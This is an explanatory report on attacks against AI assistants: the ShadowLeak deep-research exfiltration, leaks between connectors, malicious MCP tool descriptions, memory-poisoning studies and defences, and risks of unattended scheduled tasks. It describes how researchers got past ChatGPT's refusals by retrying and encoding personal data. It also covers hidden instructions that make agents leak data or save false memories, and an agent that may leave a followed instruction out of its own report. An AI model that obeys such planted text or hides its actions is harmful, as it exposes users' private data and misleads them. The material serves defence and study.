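*ShadowLeak*, by the security firm Radware, describes an attack on ChatGPT's deep research tool, which spends five to 30 minutes gathering material for a report. Radware connected the tool to a Gmail mailbox and let it browse the web, which was a normal way to use it.

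The attacker first sends the victim an ordinary-looking email about a company reorganisation. Like the fake invoice in the bills routine, the email can carry hidden instructions, for example in tiny or white text. The victim's mailbox also contains a genuine message from the personnel department that includes an employee's name and address.

The attack takes effect only when the victim asks deep research to go through the day's emails and collect information about a new employee process. The victim doesn't have to do anything else, such as click a link or open the attacker's email.

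Deep research reads both messages. Following the hidden instructions, it takes the name and address from the genuine message, encodes them, and adds them to the end of a URL. It then opens the URL, which sends the data to a server the attacker controls, where the request is recorded.

Radware needed several attempts to achieve this. ChatGPT refused a plain request to send the data out, and refused again when the researchers presented the request as the user's own. Later versions of the request got ChatGPT to open the attacker's address some of the time, but often without the personal details. The researchers found that OpenAI's restrictions didn't behave the same way on every attempt, so an instruction to keep trying helped them get past the restrictions.

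Encoding the data removed the last obstacle. The model converted the name and address into a string of letters and digits before passing the request on, and Radware concluded that the software carrying out the request no longer recognised them as personal information. The final version worked every time in repeated tests, though Radware doesn't say how many it ran. Radware reports no theft from real users.

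Deep research runs its browser on OpenAI's servers, so the data left from there. The victim's computer never contacted the attacker, so neither its security software nor an employer's network filter had anything to detect. Radware also reports that ChatGPT did not ask for confirmation or show any sign of the leak.

Earlier attacks of this kind had mostly relied on the user's own app to send out the stolen data. The assistant would put an image in its answer, and the app would send the data when it loaded the image from the attacker's address. OpenAI had responded by limiting the sites from which ChatGPT could load images, but Radware found no comparable limit on the addresses that deep research could open directly.

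Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 and sent a more reliable version of the attack the next day. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, then acknowledged the flaw and marked it as resolved on 3 September. Radware published its findings on 18 September and later bypassed the fix with an attack it called ZombieAgent.

Radware tested only Gmail, but argues that the method would also work through other services deep research could read, for example with a PDF in Google Drive or an invitation in Outlook. That seems likely, since the attack relied on the text and not on anything specific to Gmail. Radware suggests stripping hidden text from emails before an agent reads them, but thinks it would help more to monitor whether the agent's actions still match the user's request. Radware sells protection for AI agents, so it has a financial interest in that recommendation.

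### Leaks from one connector to another

The attacker in ShadowLeak needed a web browser to get the data out. Another connector can also send data out, because whoever operates a search service receives each query, which can include the stolen data.

Security researcher Johann Rehberger tested this in 2025 and described the results in *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data* on his blog, Embrace The Red. At the time, OpenAI let users add their own connectors to deep research only if these offered exactly two tools, "search" and "fetch". Rehberger built a connector that met this requirement and recorded everything it received. He also connected Linear, which software teams use to track tasks and bugs, and asked ChatGPT for a table of all open issues.

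ChatGPT sent sensitive information from the Linear tickets to Rehberger's server. In one case it combined the details of a live system and its login credentials from several tickets into a single query. Rehberger had planted instructions to make a leak more likely, so his test doesn't show how often this would happen by accident. But according to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT could use information from connectors when it wrote web searches, so some sharing was part of the normal design. Rehberger also found that the user's stored memories might go to the tools.

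He also accidentally exposed ChatGPT to instructions from an old test of another company's coding agent, which were still in one ticket. ChatGPT found them during the research and apparently began looking for a Slack tool so that it could post a message.

OAuth worked as intended. Linear's token never went to Rehberger's server, and the server had no permission to read Linear. The model read the tickets using the Linear connector's permission, then included their contents in a call to Rehberger's server. In Rehberger's terms, all the connected tools share one trust boundary, so data the agent can read from one tool can end up in any other.

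A company can't forbid all such transfers, because users often connect two services to make them. The bills routine, for example, is meant to copy a due date from the mailbox into the calendar. The same ability would let the assistant put an account number into a query to a shopping service, and each call might pass the software's checks. To tell the two transfers apart, the software would need information about where the data came from and where the user would want it to go.

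Keeping connectors switched on is convenient, but it makes unwanted transfers more likely. PYMNTS reports that once a user has connected a service to Claude, it is available in every conversation. A connector that someone added months ago to book a restaurant may still be available when they ask about a medical letter. Rehberger advises people not to enable sensitive sources, such as a work mailbox, alongside connectors they have little reason to trust. He also notes that ChatGPT listed the tools it used and the data it sent them in a side panel. But a research task often runs for ten minutes or more, and few people will watch the panel for that long.

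### Hostile connectors

The connector itself may also be malicious. Its operator writes the tool descriptions, which the model reads before it calls any tool. A description is supposed to explain when to use the tool, but it can contain other instructions too. Rehberger added a harmless one to his, telling ChatGPT to write its queries in the voice of a caveman, and it did.

The operator also controls what the tools return. A user might install a connector for comparing electricity prices and get accurate prices for weeks, until one answer includes an instruction for the model to look up last month's bank transactions and send them with the next query. If the model complies, the operator's server receives the data as input to an ordinary price search.

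MCP lets a server label its tools, for example as read-only or destructive. An assistant could use these labels to decide which calls need the user's approval. But the server's operator writes the labels, and a dishonest operator can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. In a March post, the protocol's maintainers call all the labels hints and tell developers not to trust them unless they trust the server (Model Context Protocol, 2026). By default, a tool with no labels counts as one that may change or destroy something.

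A connector can change after the user has approved it. The Model Context Protocol specification allows a server to change its list of tools, which an honest operator needs to do when adding features. A check at installation therefore can't rule out a malicious tool description appearing later, perhaps after somebody has bought the connector or broken into its server. Names offer little protection, since two servers can each have a tool called "search" and the servers' own names may not be unique.

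The specification recommends that the assistant show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, to prevent malicious or accidental leaks. A user who read the query closely could have spotted the credentials in Rehberger's test. But most people wouldn't understand encoded data such as ShadowLeak's even if they saw it. Companies can also choose how fully to follow the recommendation.

Some MCP servers run on the user's own computer. Anthropic warns that these have the same permissions as any other program there, so a malicious one may be able to read the user's files without tricking the model. They can also come in a plugin, which may bundle several connectors with other components, so a user who installs a plugin may be adding more than they realise.

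Anthropic advises people to choose verified extensions from its own directory. In September it opened a portal where developers submit plugins for review, according to its release notes. Since August it has also offered automatic scanning for malicious content when someone uploads or edits a third-party plugin, but only to organisations on its Enterprise plan.

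## Memory: what is stored and how it can be corrupted

When the morning-bills task ends, the emails the assistant read leave the model's context. The fake invoice has no further effect unless a later run fetches it. But if the assistant saves something from the invoice to memory, that text can return in other conversations for months. Memory poisoning means causing an assistant to store a false fact or hostile instruction that affects later conversations.

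### What assistants remember

The simplest kind of memory is a list of saved facts. The assistant adds a short sentence to the list when the user asks it to, as in "remember that Dana is my accountant", or on its own if something seems worth keeping. ChatGPT's saved memories work this way, and users can read and delete them in the settings.

ChatGPT and Gemini can also use past chats to tailor an answer, even if the user never asked them to remember anything. The software may search old chats when a new question comes in, or a model may summarise them in advance. Either way, the user may not have a short list of memories to check.

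Claude's memory was originally a summary of the user's conversations. In July 2026 Anthropic switched to separate entries, which makes it easier to find and remove a wrong statement. Since August, ordinary chats and Cowork have shared the same memory. Users no longer have to repeat information in both, but something Claude picks up from files in Cowork can now affect a chat about another subject. By default, Claude leaves sensitive topics out of its memory.

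Project memory belongs to a group of conversations and files about one subject, such as a house purchase. Keeping it separate stops details of the purchase from appearing in unrelated conversations and limits how far a bad entry can spread.

A skill is a stored set of instructions, sometimes with code, that the assistant loads when a task seems to need it. A skill for the bills routine might explain how to recognise a bill and what to write in the calendar. Companies don't usually call skills memory, but skills carry the same risk because they are also text saved earlier and loaded into a later context. Unlike a false fact, which may affect an answer, a bad line in a skill can change what the assistant does every time it performs the job.

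### Write, store, retrieve, use

A memory passes through four stages, and different parts of the system make the decisions at each.

At the write stage, the chat model may decide what to save by calling a memory tool. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the designs of the main assistants as of spring 2026 in *Hidden in Memory*, partly from leaked copies of the assistants' standing instructions. ChatGPT and Claude had such a tool, while the leaked Gemini instructions showed nothing comparable. The main danger is that the model mistakes a sentence in a document for a request from the user.

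Other systems leave the decision to a memory manager, a second model that reads each exchange afterwards and picks out facts to keep. In the version tested, the manager saw the user's question and the assistant's answer but not the document, so an instruction planted in the document could reach memory only by affecting the answer. Working as managers on the same set of GPT-5.4 conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 saved the attacker's memory in 27% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 76%.

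Ordinary software handles most of the storage, although some systems use a model to merge duplicates and resolve contradictions. This can remove the record of where a fact came from. Without that record, "The electricity company has a new account number" reads the same whether the user typed it or it came from a stranger's email. If the system is set to keep newer information over older, a false entry may also replace a true one.

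Assistants retrieve memories in several ways. According to Pulipaka and colleagues, ChatGPT put every saved memory into the context. Other systems search for entries similar in meaning to the user's message, or have a small model choose the relevant ones. A search can miss something important, and an attacker can get a planted entry retrieved by wording it like a question the user is likely to ask.

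Finally, the chat model decides how much weight to give each memory. Retrieved memories often sit among the company's standing instructions, which models learn to trust. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Hippo Bench*, point out that an instruction planted through a stranger's email can avoid defences built for untrusted tool results, because it comes back in one of the most trusted parts of the context. Claude's standing instructions included a warning, meant to reduce this risk, that stored memories might be malicious.

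### From pranks to planted recommendations

In May 2024, Johann Rehberger demonstrated memory poisoning by getting ChatGPT to save false memories from a document, an image and a web page. One of them was that the user was 102 years old. In September he published a more serious attack, this time on ChatGPT's Mac app. An instruction saved in memory made ChatGPT send him the user's messages and its own replies in every new conversation, hidden in image addresses.

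OpenAI blocked that way of sending data out, but untrusted content could still plant a memory. Assistants have since gained connectors and other tools that an attacker can misuse through a planted memory. Radware's ZombieAgent, for example, used memory in an attack on connected accounts. Attackers can also use a language model to try out different wordings, whereas Rehberger wrote his by hand.

Some businesses have used the technique for promotion rather than theft. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that companies were trying to plant favourable memories in AI assistants through links, often behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking the button opened the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft found more than 50 different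 prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries.

Those figures count attempts, so they don't measure how many assistants saved the recommendation or gave worse advice because of it. The method is worrying because the request arrives as the user's own message. An assistant that correctly ignores instructions in web pages might still follow this one.

### How often a planted memory takes hold

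Pulipaka and colleagues measured how often an attack succeeds at each stage. Their attacker can change something the user will show the assistant, such as a web page or shared document, but can't see the user's saved memories or take part in the later conversation. The user asks an ordinary question about the document, which contains a request, written as if by the user, to save a false memory.

The researchers used one model to propose wordings for this text and another to explain why some failed. They kept the best wording as a template into which an attacker could insert any false memory. They tested it on 700 pairs, each with a document and a false memory. The documents came from 15 types of source, including news articles, legal filings and code. In 500 pairs, the false memory was meant to change what the assistant said, for instance by recording a favourite brand the user didn't have.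 In the other 200, it was meant to change what the assistant did, such as where it sent exported files.

GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the false memories about what to say and 91.5% of those about what to do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better, saving 64.2% and 6.5%. The attack's wording made a large difference. When a simpler attack from earlier work put the false memories about what to say in a fake user review, GPT-5.5 saved only 4.2% of them and Claude saved none, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still saved 62.4%.

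When Claude didn't save the memory, it often told the user that the document contained a suspicious instruction. The GPT models usually just answered the question. Ignoring the instruction without a warning prevents the immediate harm, but the user doesn't learn that the document is hostile and may open it again with another assistant.

The researchers also tried 25 attacks by hand on the live ChatGPT and Claude websites, and 24 worked on each. They had picked these from attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the result shows that the method can work on real products, but not how often it would.

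To test the later stages, the researchers started new conversations without the original document. Only half of the new requests were about a subject related to the planted memory. The researchers tested actions in a simulated workspace built with OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent.

The end-to-end rate is the product of the rates at the write, retrieval and use stages, where each rate counts only the cases that got through the stage before. For GPT-5.5, 100 of the planted actions had a related request later. The model saved 79 of them, a memory manager retrieved 78 of those 79, and the agent acted on 65 of the 78:

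0.790 × 0.987 × 0.833 = 0.650, or 65.0%

For memories about what to say, the same calculation gives 1.000 × 0.950 × 0.611, or 58.0%. The table shows the results for actions with a related request.

| Model | Saved | Retrieved, if saved | Used, if retrieved | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 83.0% | 97.6% | 81.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.0% | 98.7% | 83.3% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 90.1% | 86.3% | 63.0% |
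| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.0% | 96.9% | 95.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 3.0% |

Claude saved only three of the 100 memories but acted on all three, so nearly all its protection came from not saving memories. When the researchers put memories into storage directly, Claude used 60% of those meant to trigger an action on a related request. The study does not cover the models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in the autumn.

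The headline figure of 99.8% overstates the danger. It measures only how often the assistant saved a planted memory, covers only memories about what to say, and applies only after the user has given the assistant the hostile document. Whether the later request relates to the planted memory matters even more. When the request was unrelated, the attack's end-to-end success rate on GPT-5.5 fell to 0% for what the model said and 2% for what it did. If one task in ten were related to the planted memory, the planted actions would succeed in roughly 8% of tasks.

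However, a stored memory can take effect in each new task, so a rate of 8% per task is still a concern for someone who uses the assistant every day and never checks what it has saved.

The retrieval method also affects how often a bad memory influences unrelated conversations. Putting every memory into the context raised the rate at which GPT-5.5 took planted actions on unrelated requests from 2% to 11%. When memories were instead searched by meaning, returning five rather than 15 greatly reduced how often planted opinions and preferences came up in unrelated conversations. It made almost no difference for planted actions, which the search returned about 99% of the time either way.

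### An uninvited guest in the calendar

A planted rule can be ordinary. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026) hid one in a quiz question about nutrition, telling the agent to remember to invite a certain email address whenever it created a calendar event. Later, the user asked the agent to add a research meeting to the calendar. If the attack worked, the agent created the meeting correctly but also invited the attacker, who could then see the title, time and description.

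The researchers tested "harness-based agents", their term for a model plus the software that runs its loop, tools and memory. They used OpenClaw and Claude Code but ran both agents on DeepSeek and Qwen models, so the results are weak evidence about Claude itself. They combined 30 quiz questions with four rules (for calendars, email, shared documents and forms) and presented each combination as text, an image and a PDF.

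Across all of these, Claude Code saved the rule in 66.9% of attempts and OpenClaw in 73.7%. Once the rule was in memory, it caused a leak in a new session 81.7% of the time in Claude Code and 55.5% in OpenClaw. The calendar rule caused leaks most often, at 96.7% and 87.8% respectively. These leak rates assume the rule has already been saved, so they are not success rates for the whole attack.

Plain text was much more dangerous than the other formats. OpenClaw saved the rule from 99.4% of text samples, compared with 54.5% of images. The researchers suggest this is because the agent needs an extra tool to read an image or PDF, which makes it more likely to treat the contents as untrusted. In the bills routine, most of the attacker's words would arrive as plain email text, and the user has asked the assistant to create calendar events every morning.

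### Agents that save nearly everything

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested agents that process each incoming email or calendar invitation and add it to memory. In one attack, the attacker sends an email falsely claiming that a colleague's address has changed. When the user later asks the agent to write to that colleague, it uses the attacker's address.

The researchers ran 16 such scenarios on five memory systems with four models, most of them small or cheap ones such as GPT-5.4-mini. The systems saved the planted content about 98% of the time, and it changed the agent's behaviour in about 60% of cases. The save rate is high mostly because the systems are designed to keep almost everything they receive. An assistant that saves only a few selected facts would be harder to poison this way. The 60% figure is more informative because it shows how readily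 an agent relies on a memory once it has one.

A common defence is to ask a model to look for prompt injection. When ChatGPT was asked to do this, it caught 85% of the payloads written as commands but only 6% of those that stated a false fact or made a polite request. This matters for the bills routine because companies also send genuine emails about new addresses and account numbers.

Planted memories can also take effect long after they are stored. Das and colleagues had a test email assistant read one hostile email, then ran 100 harmless sessions before the user mentioned something private, such as their income. With Gemini 3.1 Pro and no defence, the attack still sent the private details to the attacker in 80% to 100% of runs, depending on the type of memory. With GPT-5-mini, it succeeded in 15% to 85%. The researchers had refined each attack email over as many as 40 rounds against a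 copy of the system, so these figures apply to a patient attacker who knows the design well.

### Asking before saving

The most obvious defence is to ask the user before saving anything from outside content. Huang and colleagues tested a reminder for the agent to get explicit confirmation before storing a rule from an outside source. In the calendar test, it cut the share of PDF attacks that Claude Code saved from 83.3% to 6.7%, but the share for plain text fell only from 96.7% to 84.4%. The reminder also required confirmation before the agent disclosed anything because of a stored rule, but once the rule was in memory, the attack succeeded 96.7% of the time with or without the reminder.

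Pulipaka and colleagues found that a short warning about external content lowered GPT-5.5's write rate only from 99.8% to 94.6%, while a longer one that a program had refined through repeated tests lowered it to 1.2%. When the attacker adapted to the longer warning, the rate rose to 15.2%, and for Kimi K2.6 it rose from 6.2% to 64.6%. The loss of usefulness was small, since every model still used its memory tool for at least 98.6% of genuine requests to remember something.

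Both studies tested instructions that the model could disregard. Software that blocks the memory tool until the user clicks a button would be a stronger safeguard. Its value would depend on whether people recognise a bad entry, which neither study measured.

### Screening what goes in

A company can also check each proposed memory with separate software. *MemSentry* (Roy and Basu, 2026) describes a system that accepts an entry, holds it for human review or quarantines it, based on the entry's source, its meaning and what it could affect. In the paper's test, the system caught every attack from an outside source. This is less impressive than it sounds because one of its rules quarantines anything from an unverified outside source, whatever it says. The system got the same perfect score when a simple word-matching program handled the text analysis.

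Roy and Basu's harder test used ten pairs of nearly identical requests, one safe and one unsafe. The best of four methods distinguished the safe request from the unsafe one in three pairs. GPT-4 generated all the scenarios, which concerned a company's security systems, so results might differ for a personal inbox. In the bills routine, a strict rule against unverified senders would block the fake invoice, but probably also a real notice from a new supplier.

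Torres and colleagues' defence, AM-Sentry, checks entries when the agent saves and retrieves them. With the strictest settings, the average attack success rate fell below 12% for three of the four models and to 20% for Llama. In the detailed results for one memory system, the score for how closely the agents' answers matched the correct ones fell by at most about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a good trade, but the researchers didn't test the defence against attackers who knew about it. *MemPoison* (2026), a broader benchmark, found that existing checks on entries being saved are much less effective when attacks go beyond directly planting a bad entry.

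Screening software can miss false memories that contain no instructions. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) added such statements to a standard test of assistant memory, including a wrong number of playlists on the user's Spotify account. Although they made up only 1.2% of the stored material, the share of questions the system answered correctly fell from 85% to 30%. The screening software accepted all 360 false memories.

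The tested product came from Karunanidhi's own company, which makes the poor result more credible. He argues that a better text filter wouldn't solve the problem, because a program can't tell from the sentence alone how many playlists somebody has. It would need to check another source.

### Recording where an entry came from

An assistant can instead record the source of each memory and trust some sources less. Karunanidhi's system ranked entries by adding a score for similarity to the question and a score for the source. At the default setting, a trusted source could make up for a similarity gap of at most 0.175. The false entries gained 0.32 in similarity just by being worded like the question, so the defence had no measurable effect.

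Giving the source more weight worked better in a collection where most outside material was harmless, raising accuracy under attack from 32% to 70%. But when the correct answers came from outside sources, the system found none of the entries it needed for 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4%. That would be a serious problem for the bills routine, where nearly all due dates and account numbers come from other people's emails. Karunanidhi suggests reserving a limited number of places for outside material instead of lowering its score, but he hasn't built this.

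Das and colleagues compared four simple rules and measured the trade-offs of each. The table shows their results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a list of saved facts and with searchable past chats. "Useful" is the average success rate on seven kinds of ordinary task, and "attacked" is the attack success rate after 100 harmless sessions.

| Rule | Saved facts: useful | Saved facts: attacked | Past chats: useful | Past chats: attacked |
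|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 74% | 85% | 99% | 85% |
| Store only the user's messages | not tested | not tested | 89% | 5% |
| Store nothing after reading email | 54% | 0% | 71% | 5% |
| Cut each entry to 80 characters | 59% | 85% | 89% | 30% |
| Block sending after untrusted content | 51% | 0% | 71% | 0% |

The averages don't show that some tasks fail completely. An assistant that can't send anything after reading email can't reply to an email, although it can do most other things. Storing only the user's messages reduces performance less overall, but the assistant forgets its own plans and suggestions. This restriction also wouldn't stop the companies in Microsoft's report, because their prompts look like the user's messages.

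*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes a more selective approach. Each memory entry is labeled with its origin when it is saved, and later summaries can't make that origin count as more trusted. The assistant may not send data to an address from an untrusted source unless separate evidence has confirmed the address. This is close to Norm Hardy's rule for the confused deputy.

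The system blocked all 1,152 attempts in a test of four published attacks, which had succeeded 38.2% of the time without it. The agents completed 264 of 384 ordinary tasks both with and without the defence. These are the best figures for any memory defence described here, though they come from the system's own developers. The system protects against risky actions more than false beliefs, so an assistant could still give someone the wrong due date for a bill.

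### Expiry and user review

Deleting old memories limits how long a bad one can do harm, but it is hard to choose which ones to delete. A planted rule can survive 100 harmless sessions, so memories would need to expire fairly quickly for this to help much, and that would also delete useful ones, such as the name of the user's accountant.

*Forget to Improve* (2026) tested selective forgetting on small models running on users' own devices. Its system scored memory entries by usefulness and source, then dropped the lowest-scoring ones. Planted entries that got into memory fell to a fifth of their initial presence within three rounds, while genuine ones remained. Without the source score, attacks succeeded about 80% of the time, because a planted entry can look very useful. Attackers who could fake the source regained some of that success.

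Users can also review what the assistant has saved. This works best with a list of separate entries, such as Claude now has. Das and colleagues note that systems which search stored conversations may leave no trace the user can inspect. Even in a readable list, a planted entry may look ordinary, such as a preference for a certain brand or a colleague's new address. None of these studies tested whether people would notice. Still, only the user can easily tell that a statement about their own life is false, so it makes sense to check the list after an assistant has worked through unfamiliar documents. Deleting the document or the chat may not delete the memory.

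### Privacy without an attacker

Memory can expose private information even when every entry is true and no one is attacking the system. People often give assistants information for one purpose that they wouldn't want used for another. Someone might tell Claude one evening that they have lost their job, then ask it the next day to draft a reply to the electricity company. Trying to help, Claude might mention the job loss as a reason for needing more time, and the user might send the draft without reading it closely. Pulipaka and colleagues cite earlier research showing that stored memories can affect conversations where they don't belong and can make an assistant too eager to agree with the user.

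Connected tools increase the exposure of stored memories, because the memories may reach those tools too, as in Rehberger's connector tests. On a shared computer, an unprompted suggestion from the assistant may reveal a user's illness to a relative.

Leaving sensitive topics out of memory by default reduces these risks, but software has to identify them, and an innocent entry such as "Appointment every Tuesday at the clinic on Mill Street" can reveal a lot without naming an illness. Project memory helps people who keep their projects separate. For a single delicate question, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini offer a temporary or incognito chat that doesn't add to memory.

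## Scheduled and event-triggered tasks: acting while the user is away

A planted memory has no effect until a later conversation retrieves it, and a scheduled task starts later conversations automatically. The morning-bills routine starts one at seven every day, whether or not the user is awake.

### What a task consists of

A scheduled task combines an instruction, a rule for when to run it, and access to the accounts it needs. According to Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork*, Claude proposes a name, a schedule and wording for the task, which the user accepts by clicking "Schedule", and saves the user's prompt as the task's instructions. Users who set up a task by hand in Cowork also choose its approval mode, which applies to every run until they change it.

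An event-triggered task runs when something happens rather than at a set time. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* tells users to review a trigger, a condition and a prompt. For electricity bills that arrive in Gmail, the trigger could be a new message, the condition could be that it comes from the electricity company, and the prompt could be to put the due date in the calendar.

A task uses the connectors the user has already set up, but its instructions are separate from that access. In ChatGPT, for example, a user can send a friend a link to a task that includes the instructions and schedule but no credentials, memories or earlier results. The friend's copy then works on the friend's accounts. This protects the sender's mailbox, but the friend should read the instructions carefully first, because somebody else wrote them and they will run on the friend's own mail, perhaps every hour.

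### What happens at each run

At the set time, the software assembles a context and starts the agent loop. The model fetches fresh content, uses its tools and writes a result. OpenAI's *Set up scheduled tasks* gives the example of a weekday briefing at nine o'clock that uses that day's meetings and the latest relevant emails. ChatGPT can announce the result by push notification or email and keeps a history of the runs.

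OpenAI suggests running a task once in an ordinary chat and improving the result before scheduling the task. This is a good way to catch misunderstandings, such as an assistant that treats receipts as bills. But when the task reads email, the trial covers only messages that have already arrived, so it can't show how the assistant will handle later ones.

The sample instruction also tells ChatGPT not to send messages or change events. Copying that line is a good idea, although the model may not follow it.

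Most of a run's context disappears when the run ends. The instruction and the connections remain, along with any memories the assistant saved and any changes it made in other services. ChatGPT's monitoring tasks, which check for a change and notify the user, can also use information from previous runs. They need this information because an assistant can't report that a price has fallen without knowing the old price. But if the assistant misreads a figure in one run, that error can make its answer wrong in a later one.

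The products differ in whether the computer that runs a task keeps its files afterwards. Each of Claude's cloud sessions gets a temporary environment that Anthropic later removes, along with any malicious program Claude downloaded there. Gemini Spark's remote computer keeps its files, and Google warns that a planted instruction could lead Spark to install compromised software there that continues to steal data.

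### ChatGPT, Gemini Spark and Claude compared

OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT's scheduling on 25 August 2026. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Free accounts can now access ChatGPT's upgraded task scheduling tool* that free users could now schedule tasks and that paying users could set tasks to run when something happens in Gmail, Slack or GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The table shows the main differences between the three products, according to the companies' own instructions.

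| | ChatGPT | Gemini Spark | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed runs | hourly at most on paid plans, daily on Free | at a set date and time, once or repeatedly | hourly at most |
| Event triggers | Gmail, Slack and GitHub, from the Plus plan up | yes, such as a delayed flight | none among the schedule options |
| Limits on volume | 3 to 15 active tasks, depending on the plan; 30 event-triggered runs an hour and 720 a day | 15 tasks running at once | none listed for schedules |
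| When an action needs approval | the task pauses | Spark asks for confirmation | the task waits or finishes without the tool |
| With every device off | runs, unless it needs local files | schedules don't run | runs, unless it needs a local folder |

OpenAI's limits on event-triggered runs apply to all of a user's event-triggered tasks combined. Spark limits how many tasks can run at once, and it skips a scheduled run that comes due while 15 tasks are already running, so the bills routine could miss a due date.

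Approvals can also interrupt the routine. OpenAI says a task may need approval to send a message or change outside data, in which case it pauses until the user reviews the action. The seven o'clock run might find a bill and then wait all day for approval to add it to the calendar. With Claude, the run may instead finish without using the tool that needed permission, so the user could get a summary of the bill but no calendar entry. Both results are safer than an unwanted action, but the inconvenience gives the user a reason to turn approvals off.

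Google's instructions state that schedules don't run while the user's device is off, but also that if a schedule runs while the user is offline, the user may be unable to stop an unintended action. These statements are a little hard to reconcile. The second presumably covers a device that has lost its connection, or a task that started earlier and continued in the remote browser.

Claude's other products offer more triggers than Cowork. Anthropic says cloud tasks in Claude Code, its programming tool, can also start in response to a GitHub event or a request from another program.

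Always-on agents need less instruction than any of these. *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026) reports that dots can look through connected apps and run scheduled checks between conversations, but that this research is read-only. The limit should prevent a dot from deleting a file on its own initiative. It protects private data less well, because the ShadowLeak attack needed only tools for searching, reading and opening web pages.

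An unattended run also no longer has to stop at every login page. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reported on 2 December that dots can now sign in to websites with logins from ChatGPT's Password Manager. A dot could then fetch a bill from behind a login at night, but a dot that had read a hostile page could also reach more of the user's accounts.

### Nobody is watching

A user who is watching may notice the assistant opening an unfamiliar site and stop it. If the task runs unattended, the same mistake continues until the task ends or a software check blocks it, and the user learns about it from the report, if at all.

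The report may not help much, because the assistant that went wrong also writes it, and a model that has followed a hidden instruction may well not mention it. Some monitoring tasks are designed to notify the user only when they find something relevant, so a run that found nothing looks the same to the user as a run that missed the bill. OpenAI notes that a task can use part of the user's allowance even when it posts no update, so a falling allowance may be the only visible sign that it ran.

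Google says Gemini can make bulk changes to a user's private to-do lists in Google Tasks without asking for confirmation. A user at the keyboard would probably notice if half a list vanished, but after an overnight run they might not remember what had been on it.

Anthropic advises users to begin with low-risk jobs such as summaries, check the results after each run, and pause tasks they no longer use. It tells them not to schedule work that involves sensitive files, purchases or messages sent on their behalf. This advice is sensible but hard to follow completely. Anthropic lists a daily summary of the user's email as a common use for scheduled tasks, and most mailboxes contain something sensitive. Checking every result uses some of the time the task was supposed to save, and people are likely to check less often after a few weeks without problems. Anthropic still holds the user responsible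 for whatever a scheduled task does.

### Old permissions in new circumstances

A user might connect a mailbox so that an assistant can check it for bills every morning. Six months later, the mailbox may also contain letters from a divorce lawyer, and the assistant still searches it. The same permission now exposes much more of the user's private life.

The company can also change the circumstances in which a task runs. In early November 2026, Anthropic said that scheduled tasks which individual subscribers had created before 6 October, and which ran on their own computers, would keep running there. Later that month, it said that tasks created on the user's computer move to the cloud automatically. Many users will welcome this because their tasks no longer depend on an open laptop, but some may have relied on closing the laptop to stop a task at night, which no longer works.

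Turning Spark off pauses a user's schedules, and Google resumes them automatically when the user turns it on again. Someone who turned Spark off because a schedule made a worrying mistake, then turned it on months later to plan a holiday, would also restart the faulty schedule. However, turning Spark off deletes the logins in its remote browser, so a schedule that needs one should stop at the login page.

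When a user connects a financial account, ChatGPT may create a recurring task called "Weekly finances update" without being asked, and the user has to pause or delete it if they don't want it. The direct risk is small because the task only summarises information for the account's owner, but someone who linked a bank to ask one question may find that ChatGPT now reads their transactions every week. Anthropic is more cautious and doesn't let scheduled tasks in Claude use linked financial accounts.

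Defaults can give a task more access than it needs. According to Anthropic's instructions from April 2026, a new cloud task in Claude Code included every connector the user had at that moment, unless the user removed some. A programmer who wanted a daily summary of bug reports could therefore also have given the task access to their email.

### When a stranger's email starts the run

A stranger who emails a fake invoice has to wait for the assistant to read it if the bills task runs at seven every morning. But if the task runs whenever an email arrives, the stranger's email starts it, so the stranger can choose to send it at three in the morning, when the user is asleep.

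An event trigger also gives the attacker more attempts. A daily task reads all of yesterday's mail in one context, where thirty nearly identical invoices might look suspicious to the model. If each email starts its own run, the attacker can try thirty wordings in an hour, each in a fresh context. ChatGPT may group several events, which would reduce the number of attempts. Enough emails could also use up the hourly limit, and OpenAI doesn't explain what happens to a genuine bill that arrives after that.

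The danger of an event-triggered task depends on who can cause the event. A task triggered by email is riskier than one triggered by a flight delay, because strangers can easily send an email. In Slack, anyone who can post in a monitored channel can start a run. On GitHub, the event is a pull request (a proposed code change), which anyone can submit on many public projects.

ChatGPT lets users restrict a Gmail task to a particular sender or subject. Filtering by sender is worthwhile because it blocks the easiest attack and prevents many unnecessary runs. If the filter is set to the electricity company's address, an ordinary message from a stranger no longer starts the task.

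But a message that passes the filter isn't necessarily safe. An attacker may have taken over the company's mail account, or may forge its address well enough to get past the mail service's checks. An honest sender can also pass on a stranger's words, as when a document-sharing service emails the user someone else's comment. A subject filter gives much less protection than a sender filter, because the attacker writes the subject line.

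The filter also does not necessarily limit what the assistant reads once it has started. Suppose the instruction is to check whether the user has already paid the bill. A genuine message from the electricity company starts the run, the assistant searches the whole mailbox for earlier payments, and the search returns the fake invoice. To prevent this, the software would have to restrict the mail search as well as the trigger.

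### The arithmetic of repetition

A small risk on each run can become a large one over many runs. Let p be the chance that a single run goes wrong, through an attack or a mistake. The chance that it goes right is then 1 − p. If the runs are independent, the chance that all n of them go right is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

An hourly task runs 720 times in 30 days. If each run has a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in those 30 days is about 51%. If each run has a 0.01% chance, it is about 7%. These failure rates are illustrative, not measurements of any product.

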